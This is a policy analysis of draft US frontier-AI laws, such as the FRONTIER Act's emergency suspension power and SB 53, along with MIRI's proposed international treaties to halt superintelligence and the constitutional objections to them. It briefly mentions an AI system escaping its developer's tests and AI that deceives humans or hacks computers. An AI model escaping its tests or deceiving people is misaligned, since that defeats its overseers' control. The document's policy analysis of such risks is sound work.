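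He concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the preemption a "generational mistake", while the technology trade group NetChoice objected to an "aggressive auditing regime". A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

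### What became of the draft

On 23 July 2026 the sponsors introduced its frontier provisions as a separate 74-page bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day, with no later action as of September.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
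| Review of whether precautions are adequate | Twice a year for large developers | At least twice a year for very large developers; others get a yearly check that they follow their own rules |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Whistle-blowers | Protected if they report breaches of federal law | No provision |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" development | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
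| Expiry of the bar on state laws | Three years | None |

The bill fixes some faults in the text it copied. It counts any theft of weights or loss of control as an incident, even if no one is injured, and its fines apply to every frontier developer. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's tests that week as something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

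It also adds a fault by letting an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. A regulator would more often need to lower it, since a fixed threshold becomes too loose as training methods improve. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" would fix this.

The bar on state laws is narrower but permanent. In California, it would probably block AB 1's outside evaluators but not SB 27's cap on research. Its wording is also unclear, because it displaces laws that impose "new substantive obligations". A court could read "new" as sparing existing duties, such as those in SB 53, even though the sponsors want a single national standard. Adding a cut-off date would settle whether those duties survive.

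#### An emergency brake

The largest addition lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The first order can last up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings. The secretary must notify Congress within three days of each order and publish final orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

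Until a final order replaced the first one, courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a month and a half of business to an order that no judge had examined. But the secretary could not keep issuing first orders on the same facts, and so could not avoid the courts indefinitely.

The bill would make this the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The clause seems to be a response to the June letter to Anthropic. But it mainly limits the reasons officials may give, since they could still use export controls if they cited a different one, such as foreign espionage.

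The bill also defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A risk can therefore count as imminent even if the disaster itself isn't close. A secretary who took the definition literally could suspend many powerful models.

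### One dangerous model under each text

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company's tests show that the model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that the safeguards often fail. The company wants to release the model tomorrow.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that its own tests suggest is dangerous. Under the 2024 model bill, the developer would need a deployment permit, and the judges would almost certainly refuse it. Under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as passed, the developer would not need permission, but the release would be illegal if a court found the risk unreasonable. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked for an injunction as soon as he learned of the tests.

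Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, the company could release the model if it published a summary of the test results at the same time. But a large developer must follow its own safety framework, so the release would be illegal if the framework forbids it. The company could rewrite the framework immediately, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue.

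S. 2938 would allow the release if the company had taken part in the testing. The June draft would have required a report and exposed the company to criticism from its auditor. The FRONTIER Act keeps SB 53's rule, including the phrase "before, or concurrently with", and relies on the Secretary of Commerce to intervene. This company may be too small for the bill's strictest reviews, which start at $5 billion of revenue over three years.

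Even those reviews apply a standard that a dangerous model might meet, because precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the company's model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and a forecast of $20 billion in benefits could justify the risk. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that risk unreasonable no matter how large the benefits were.

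### Was the dilution worth it?

One argument for the weaker texts is that governors signed them. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models, but he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The change in duties therefore probably won him over, helped by the expert report he had asked for. Hochul would not accept the RAISE Act without amendments. The AI Alliance, an industry group, had argued that developers can't foresee every harm and might stop offering advanced models in New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. A duty to publish is easier to obey because a company knows in advance whether it has complied.

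Legislators can also build on a weak law. Illinois added audits to the California model, AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act adds an emergency power to language that Californians wrote. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it imperfect but said he wanted a bill "that can actually pass this Congress".

Critics argue that these laws regulate paperwork. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which then still required reasonable safeguards and banned unreasonably risky releases. Four months later, New York dropped the ban as well. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and the state can't demand a better one. Americans for Responsible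 Innovation also considers the FRONTIER Act better than the June draft but still in need of critical changes, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The governors were willing to sign a law without the release ban, but the other cuts may not have been necessary to get their signatures. Illinois enacted an audit requirement within a year of SB 53, so California might have been able to keep its own. Passing a weak law and strengthening it later works only while legislators remain free to do so. A permanent federal bar on new state audit and reporting duties would leave that work to Congress, which has been much slower to act.

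The FRONTIER Act's bar does not clearly cover a ban on release, so a state could perhaps try one again. To address Hochul's objection about specificity, the clause could rely on an existing written finding rather than a judgment about whether a risk is unreasonable: "A large frontier developer shall not deploy a model if its own tests, or its auditor's latest report, find that the model can give an amateur effective help in making a biological weapon and that its safeguards do not reliably prevent this." A company would know whether it was allowed to release the model, but it would also have a reason to test less thoroughly, so the same law would have to specify the tests.

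## How is an international halt written?

The laws described so far bind only people and companies within one government's jurisdiction. S. 5493 and Sobel's bill would require a government to seek an international agreement, but neither contains the agreement's text. Campaigners have drafted that text separately.

### How a treaty differs from a bill

A treaty records what governments promise one another, whereas a bill sets rules that a court can punish people for breaking. Treaty articles often begin with words such as "Each State Party undertakes to prohibit", so a company that trains a forbidden model usually commits no offence until its own government has created one. Members therefore normally need to pass an implementing law with penalties.

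Signing a treaty doesn't usually bind a state. The state must also ratify it, which for a formal treaty in the United States takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An entry-into-force clause sets how many states must ratify, and sometimes which ones, before the treaty applies to anyone. If the clause names a state that never ratifies, it can stop the treaty from ever applying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the US and China, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

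Drafters rely on reports, inspections and surveillance to let states verify each other's compliance, because no police force can arrest a government that cheats. States also tend to insist on a right to withdraw from the agreement, whereas a company can't withdraw from a statute.

### The compute cap of 2023

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published one of the first complete texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, in 2023. Miotti went on to run ControlAI.

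Under the draft, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP for civilian and military purposes. Because the ban covers possession and use, every member would have to switch off GPT-4, which was trained with about twenty times that much compute. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. At the prices used earlier, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,400, so a student project could need a risk assessment.

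The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train large models with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so the cap, read literally, would miss most of their training computation. Counting operations in any format would fix this.

The proposal leaves many details of how it would work for later. Members would report their large concentrations of AI hardware to "relevant international authorities" and negotiate "in good faith" to create an agency and a procedure for inspections. In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the nuclear powers made a similar promise to negotiate disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads.

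The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. It could therefore take effect without restricting any frontier laboratory, for example if the two states were Malta and Iceland. The NPT required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other countries before it entered into force.

### MIRI's two texts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. It published a draft treaty online alongside the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the reasons and precedents for each article. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reworked the draft for MIRI into an agreement centred on the United States and China, *An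 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

The annotated treaty warns that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". On a page introducing it, MIRI explains that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and adds that "we possibly made some foolish mistakes". The treaty does contain some small mistakes. For example, the notes say the NPT has a Board of Governors, but that board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

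| | Miotti, 2023 | MIRI treaty, September 2025 | MIRI agreement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24; further training of existing models above 10^23 | Same as September |
| Supervised training | 10^21 to 10^24 | 10^22 to 10^24; 30 days' silence counts as approval | 10^22 to 10^24, with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Body | Agency to be negotiated | Agency with a 15-seat council, mostly majority votes | US-China council acting by consensus, plus a technical body |
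| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Monitored sites for every cluster above 16 H100s or the equivalent | Same as September |
| Research | No ban | Ban or supervision for most work that improves frontier AI | Narrower: work that materially advances superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Inspections at short notice | To be negotiated | Majority of the council | Both the US and China must agree |
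| Violations | Report to the UN Security Council | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | Same as September |
| End of the halt | Agency has "compelling evidence" of safety | No clause | No clause |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months, and surrender of chips | Same as September |

The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under both MIRI texts, owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a building that inspectors can enter. The inspectors would monitor power use and network traffic, and could rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly.

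The November text gives the United States and China far more power. A university in Brazil that wanted to spend $20,000 on training a model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The two governments could also amend the agreement for every member without a vote by the others. The September text has the opposite weakness. Amending it takes the consent of every member, but the council can change the compute thresholds by majority vote on a proposal from the agency's staff. With ten of the fifteen members present, six could vote to raise the cap and undo most of the treaty.

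Both texts lack an entry-into-force clause, although several of their deadlines run from the date of entry into force. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, either agreement would take effect only when every negotiating state had consented, so one reluctant country could delay it. One sentence would solve the problem: "This Agreement enters into force when the United States and the People's Republic of China have both ratified it."

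Neither text specifies how the halt ends. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in the report that presents the November agreement, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. But the agreement itself doesn't include these conditions and has unlimited duration. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points to a different model, the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which ran for 15 years and allowed a five-year extension. A fixed term forces governments to decide again whether to continue the halt, but it also lets a government that wants to resume development wait for the term to expire.

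### Three borrowed clauses

MIRI's main precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. With a numerical limit, the parties don't have to argue about what counts as a large bomb or a large training run. A seismograph can estimate the size of an explosion from another continent, but no instrument does that for a training run. Even with seismographs, the two sides argued about verification until 1990, when the treaty entered into force.

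A kiloton also does the same damage every year, whereas a FLOP produces more ability as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start, which is more than GPT-4 used. MIRI suggested in December 2025 that progress might be 60-fold a year for developers catching up with abilities that others have already reached. The cap therefore depends on the research ban, and on someone lowering the cap if methods improve despite the ban. The technical body's director could lower it immediately, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's approval.

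The inspections at short notice come from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which calls them challenge inspections. Under the CWC, any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under MIRI's November agreement, by contrast, the United States and China must both agree to an inspection or to a finding that someone has broken the agreement. The procedure would work against almost every other country, but these two, which are the most likely to build superintelligence, could each block inspections of their own data centres.

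Majority voting, as in the September text, would avoid this, but neither power is likely to join a body in which others can outvote it. A quota would be easier to accept. New START, the 2010 successor to START, let the US and Russia each carry out 18 inspections a year without a council's approval. The AI agreement already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, so a drafter could add that the US and China may each choose ten of the other's sites for inspection each year without approval. They might still not use this right, since no CWC member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

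All three drafts let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", wording found in both the NPT and the CWC. The NPT requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact could move much faster. According to Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. At that rate, they would reach 10^26 in about 12 days.

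MIRI's drafts therefore require a departing state to hand over or disable its chips during the notice period. This requirement matters far more than the length of the notice, but a government that leaves because it wants superintelligence has a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. The switches would work without the departing state's cooperation, but they would also let each side cripple the other's economy in an unrelated crisis, so generals on both sides would probably object.

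### From treaty article to domestic law

Article V of MIRI's agreement requires each member to send the technical body a register of its chip clusters within 120 days, and to update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The agreement would bind the United States, but a cloud company in Texas could refuse to provide this information unless Congress passed a law requiring it. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to implement the chemical weapons treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent.

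A domestic clause has to settle several things that the treaty article leaves open, starting with who reports. Suppose three research groups in one university building each own a server with eight H100s. Their 24 chips together exceed the limit, although no group exceeds it alone, so the duty to report should fall on whoever runs the building. The deadline must also be earlier than the treaty's, to give officials time to check the reports. The penalty must be higher than the price of a chip, about $31,000, or some owners might choose to pay it rather than report.

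**Illustrative clause (not from any bill)**

> (a) Any operator, including a federal agency, of a site that contains all or part of a covered cluster must report the cluster to the Secretary of Commerce within 45 days after the Agreement enters into force or 14 days after the cluster first meets the definition, whichever is later, and must report any change within 14 days. (b) A covered cluster is a set of AI chips, whoever owns them, that can jointly perform more than 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second and that either are in one building or work together on the same tasks. (c) The report must give the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips, and their owners must supply this information to the operator. (d) The Secretary may disclose reports only to carry out the Agreement or enforce this section. (e) Anyone who knowingly fails to report, or knowingly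 files a false report, is liable to a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for each chip.

Paragraph (b) uses 15,840 trillion operations, the capacity of 16 H100s under the agreement, so that the law would still make sense after Nvidia stopped selling them. The clause should also specify whether to use the chip's ordinary speed, as MIRI does, because manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high that assumes half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

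Drafting the clause exposes a conflict between deadlines in the treaty. In an appendix, governments are expected to need until the second year to register the smallest clusters, but Article V allows 120 days for all of them. Even an honest government would probably break the treaty in its first few months. Separate deadlines for large and small clusters would prevent that.

The other problem is secrecy. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both the United States and China, and the register has no exception for intelligence agencies, so the United States would have to tell China where its intelligence agencies keep their computers. Article VII allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, but their locations must still be registered. START dealt with a similar problem through a classified side agreement on the coordinates of weapons sites. An AI treaty would need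 something like it, perhaps with less detail for military clusters.

### Could anyone hide the chips?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s by their power lines, heat and size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought into China between 100,000 and a million H100s, which no register would list unless China tracked them down.

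By their figures, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. But that cap is far below the scale of the leading models, and the same site would need about eight months to match GPT-4's training compute and more than three years to reach 10^26. In that time a technician might report the site, or an inspector might notice its electricity bill. The agreement offers asylum to whistle-blowers and their families to encourage such reports.

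Small sites could also work together. A hundred clusters of 16 chips could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in a week if slow internet connections didn't limit them. Better methods for training across distant sites would remove that limit, so the drafters also want to restrict research on them.

Drafters have proposed many checks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements, and finds that a single source can list up to a hundred. But most checks on how chips are used are untested between rival states, and Scher and colleagues themselves call the research on them nascent.

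Verification gets harder the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. As chips accumulate, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If both sides also do matched safety research that each can verify, it can last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These numbers are not forecasts, but they cast doubt on a treaty of unlimited duration that lets the stock of chips grow. MIRI's agreement allows the council to limit chip production, and Gan's argument is a reason to make a limit compulsory from the start.

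### The ban on research

The restriction on research is probably the hardest provision for scientists to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they justify this one by arguing that better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and no government could decently monitor all of those. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) agrees that controlling compute alone would not affect progress in data and algorithms, but leaves open which research to prohibit.

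MIRI narrowed the range of research it would restrict between the two texts. The September version covered any improvement to frontier methods that would raise a model's capabilities or efficiency, and all AI research outside machine learning. The November list covers training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, and it exempts work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. The newer wording allows more harmless research. However, scientists often can't tell whether an improvement is dramatic until they have made it. The agreement partly addresses this with an office that answers questions about what is restricted and a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

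Enforcement depends on the small number of people involved. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of them. That count leaves out research done by AI. In 2025 the drafters judged that existing models were not obviously able to speed up research much, so their draft lets those models keep running. Now that Claude leads some of Anthropic's research, a handful of people could use AI to do banned research inside a monitored data centre, and it might look like ordinary chatbot use.

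The drafters foresaw that models able to automate research would require controls on use as well as training, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 keeps the original terms. A new paragraph could require data centres to keep records of long tasks carried out by AI agents, and let inspectors search those records for banned research. This would be intrusive, because the records would also contain customers' secrets.

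### Countries that stay outside

A halt could fail if one capable country refused to join. MIRI's main answer is to make membership the only way to get AI chips. Members could not sell chips or the machines that make them to outsiders without special permission. This would hurt outsiders because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine.

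The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, but three exceptions would be too many for a technology that, in MIRI's view, nobody can be allowed to build even once. The November text also gives smaller countries a reason to hesitate, because the United States and China could impose new duties on them without their consent. Requiring members to approve any amendment that imposes new duties on them would help.

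China would not accept Taiwan as a member state, so Scher and colleagues propose using the existing arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors without belonging to the NPT.

If trade restrictions fail, Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or destroy AI facilities in another country, whether or not that country has joined. The drafters cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an "armed attack", and training a model is hard to describe as one. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties, so members can't sign away the rights of a country that never agreed. The precedents that MIRI lists, such as the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, show that governments use force this way, but not that it is legal.

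MIRI replies that frightened governments would act anyway, so it is better to write down limits. An attacker would have to state its purpose publicly, stop once the threat ended and take no territory. These limits have some value in a conflict with a small state, but they would matter much less in a dispute between the two council members, where an airstrike could start a nuclear war.

### Would Washington and Beijing sign?

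Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. In its May summary, MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss could change minds. Abecassis, who co-wrote the agreement, compares it to a defensive alliance and notes that former enemies have joined forces against an urgent common threat. Britain and the Soviet Union did so in 1941, but they faced an army that had already invaded, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat or a prize.

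The drafters admit that the United States would give up its lead under their agreement. Gan offers some reassurance that a leader that paused would stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a country that is behind learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A different kind of treaty could offer the great powers more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* includes draft text for a joint project with a monopoly on building human-level AI, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Members would share the technology instead of giving it up, but MIRI considers building it far too dangerous.

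Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their agreement in a conference's proceedings in July, under the same title. The two governments took a small step of their own on 25 September, three days after President Trump's speech to the UN, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. The deal is narrower than its name suggests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, and the Chinese version of the announcement uses only "AI". Both sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits.

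In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should stay in control of major military decisions involving AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

These steps resemble the start of the path MIRI's summary laid out in May, which begins with a joint declaration on how not to use AI, followed by secure communication channels. In the next, harder steps on that path, each government would tell the other what its most powerful systems can do and what hardware they run on, and would give notice before a large training run. A notification clause could be useful to draft now, because it would not require a ban, an agency or a definition of superintelligence.

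## Which constitutional objections must a US draft answer?

A treaty can't override the US Constitution, so a company could challenge a law that implemented MIRI's agreement just as it could challenge S. 5493 or SB 27. Congress's basic power to regulate frontier AI is rarely in doubt, because training a large model is a commercial activity that crosses state lines. The disputes are about the limits on that power, and a drafter can avoid many of them by changing a few words.

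### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, a law aimed at the content of speech must pass "strict scrutiny", and few laws do. A law that regulates conduct and limits speech only as a side effect faces an easier test.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

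No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A developer could argue that they are information it has a right to publish, and the government could reply that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn an idea. The law is also unsettled on whether a model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, early in the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

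A company fighting a pause would probably argue under the First Amendment that training is how it creates speech, so limiting compute is like limiting printing presses. It could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. The government's best answer is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Court assumed that forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the US affected speech, but upheld the law because Congress was worried about data collection, regardless of what the videos were about. A pause defined by the number of training operations would also apply regardless of what a model outputs.

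S. 5493 is more open to a First Amendment challenge, because one of the traits it forbids is deceiving humans, and a court may treat that as a rule about content. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws because they could deter parody and satire. The sponsors could instead forbid systems that "obtain money, passwords or access to computers by fraud", since the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. But the bill would then not cover a system that was good only at political manipulation.

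#### Compelled safety reports

A duty to publish a safety report compels a company to speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three tests a court might apply.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
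| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Could go either way |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden | The law survives |

The main AI case so far concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal declined to do so on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to compare models. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he found no sign of "any plan to regulate or censor models". But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for a law to pass, and warned that xAI might still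 win as the case developed. xAI appealed, and in a July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), supporters of the law urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply *Zauderer*.

SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children, partly because it made businesses "opine on" those risks. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this forces it to give an opinion on a disputed scientific question. California could reply that the company reaches its own conclusions and that customers want to know whether a product is safe. No court appears to have ruled on this objection to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

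Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments. A drafter could replace "assess whether the model poses a catastrophic risk" with "publish the name, date and result of each test for help with biological weapons". The public would lose the developer's explanation of what the results mean, and the law would have to specify which tests to run.

Challengers can also use supporters' statements against a bill. xAI cited a legislative analysis to argue that AB 2013 was really about political bias. Bernal rejected the argument because the analysis's remark about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and the statute itself didn't mention bias. The argument might have been harder to dismiss if the sponsors had put the remark in the bill's findings.

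### Vagueness

Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to stop police and prosecutors from applying it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court found the rule too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough.

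The phrase "could lead to superintelligence" has the same faults. A judge would have to imagine how a system might develop over several years, with no guidance on how likely the bad outcome has to be. S. 5493 is safer because it lists specific traits, and a company whose model had already hacked into other computers would find it hard to argue that it lacked fair notice.

The Court added in *Johnson* that laws may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A draft should therefore apply its standard to a system's measured abilities, not to those of systems that might later be developed from it. Courts are also more likely to uphold a criminal law that punishes only people who know the relevant facts. It would also help to let developers get a binding answer from the regulator before training.

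Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones. xAI also argued that AB 2013 is vague because it doesn't define "high-level summary" or "dataset", according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, but the argument didn't win the injunction.

### Delegation and the agencies

The easiest way to fix a vague phrase is to add "as the Secretary determines", but that raises another objection. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let an agency fill in details only if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute on this ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fund that companies must pay into for telephone and internet access, because Congress had specified whom the fund should help and limited the charges to what was "sufficient".

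The closest precedent for a criminal AI law is probably *Touby v. United States* (1991). Chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to make new, legal ones faster than Congress could ban them, so Congress let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily. The Court upheld this power, noting that the Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard to public safety, consider listed factors and give notice. The Court left open whether a power to define crimes needs more guidance than other powers. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have been much harder to defend because it left the definition of its most dangerous tier entirely to an agency.

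Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked that authorisation to push power companies away from coal. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the president's emergency economic powers did not include tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. An agency that paused AI training under an old statute would face the same objection. A new statute can avoid it by granting the power explicitly, as in "The Secretary may prohibit the training of AI models that meet the following conditions."

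*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If Congress banned "advanced AI" without defining it, a regulator could publish a definition, but a judge who read the term differently could reject it. The Court accepted that Congress may expressly let an agency define a term. A drafter should therefore name the term the agency may define and set limits on the definition, which also helps answer the delegation objection.

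A clause that lets Congress veto agency decisions may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't cancel an agency's decision by itself. If a draft requires Congress to approve a new compute threshold, as S. 2938 does, it should therefore specify that both chambers must pass a joint resolution and send it to the president.

### Rewriting one sentence

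Suppose a campaigner proposes that "no person may develop any AI that could lead to superintelligence." The terms "could lead to" and "superintelligence" are vague. "Develop" raises a speech problem because it could cover writing a paper or teaching a class. Giving the Secretary of Commerce unlimited power to define all three terms would invite a delegation challenge.

The version below bans one physical activity, further training, after a measurable event. Congress decides what the test measures and how hard it is, and the Secretary chooses the tasks.

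**Illustrative clause (not from any bill)**

> (a) A developer must give an AI model the federal research test when the computation used to train it reaches 10^26 operations, and again after each further 10% increase. (b) No person may knowingly train a model further after it has passed the test or while a test is overdue. (c) The Secretary of Commerce must set the test by rule within 180 days of enactment. A model passes if, without human direction, it completes at least half of a set of AI research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher at least a month. (d) "Train" means to run computations that change a model's weights. Writing, publishing or teaching about AI, including publishing source code, is not training.

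Under paragraph (b), a company can't avoid liability by skipping the test. A prosecutor would prove the case with computing records and a test score, and wouldn't need expert predictions. Paragraph (d) leaves researchers free to publish, which should answer most speech objections, though a company could still make the printing press argument.

The drawback is a much narrower ban. It would not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable, or a system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at research. A company could keep using a model that had passed the test to invent better training methods, or give that model better tools without changing its weights. Nothing would be illegal until the Secretary set the test, so a missed deadline would delay the whole ban.

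A drafter could recover some of this coverage by adding a hacking test or lowering the threshold. Restoring "could lead to" would make the text cover everything, but a court might then strike down the ban before anyone enforced it.

### Takings

The government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data, the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had a claim for data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after the law warned that the government might disclose it.

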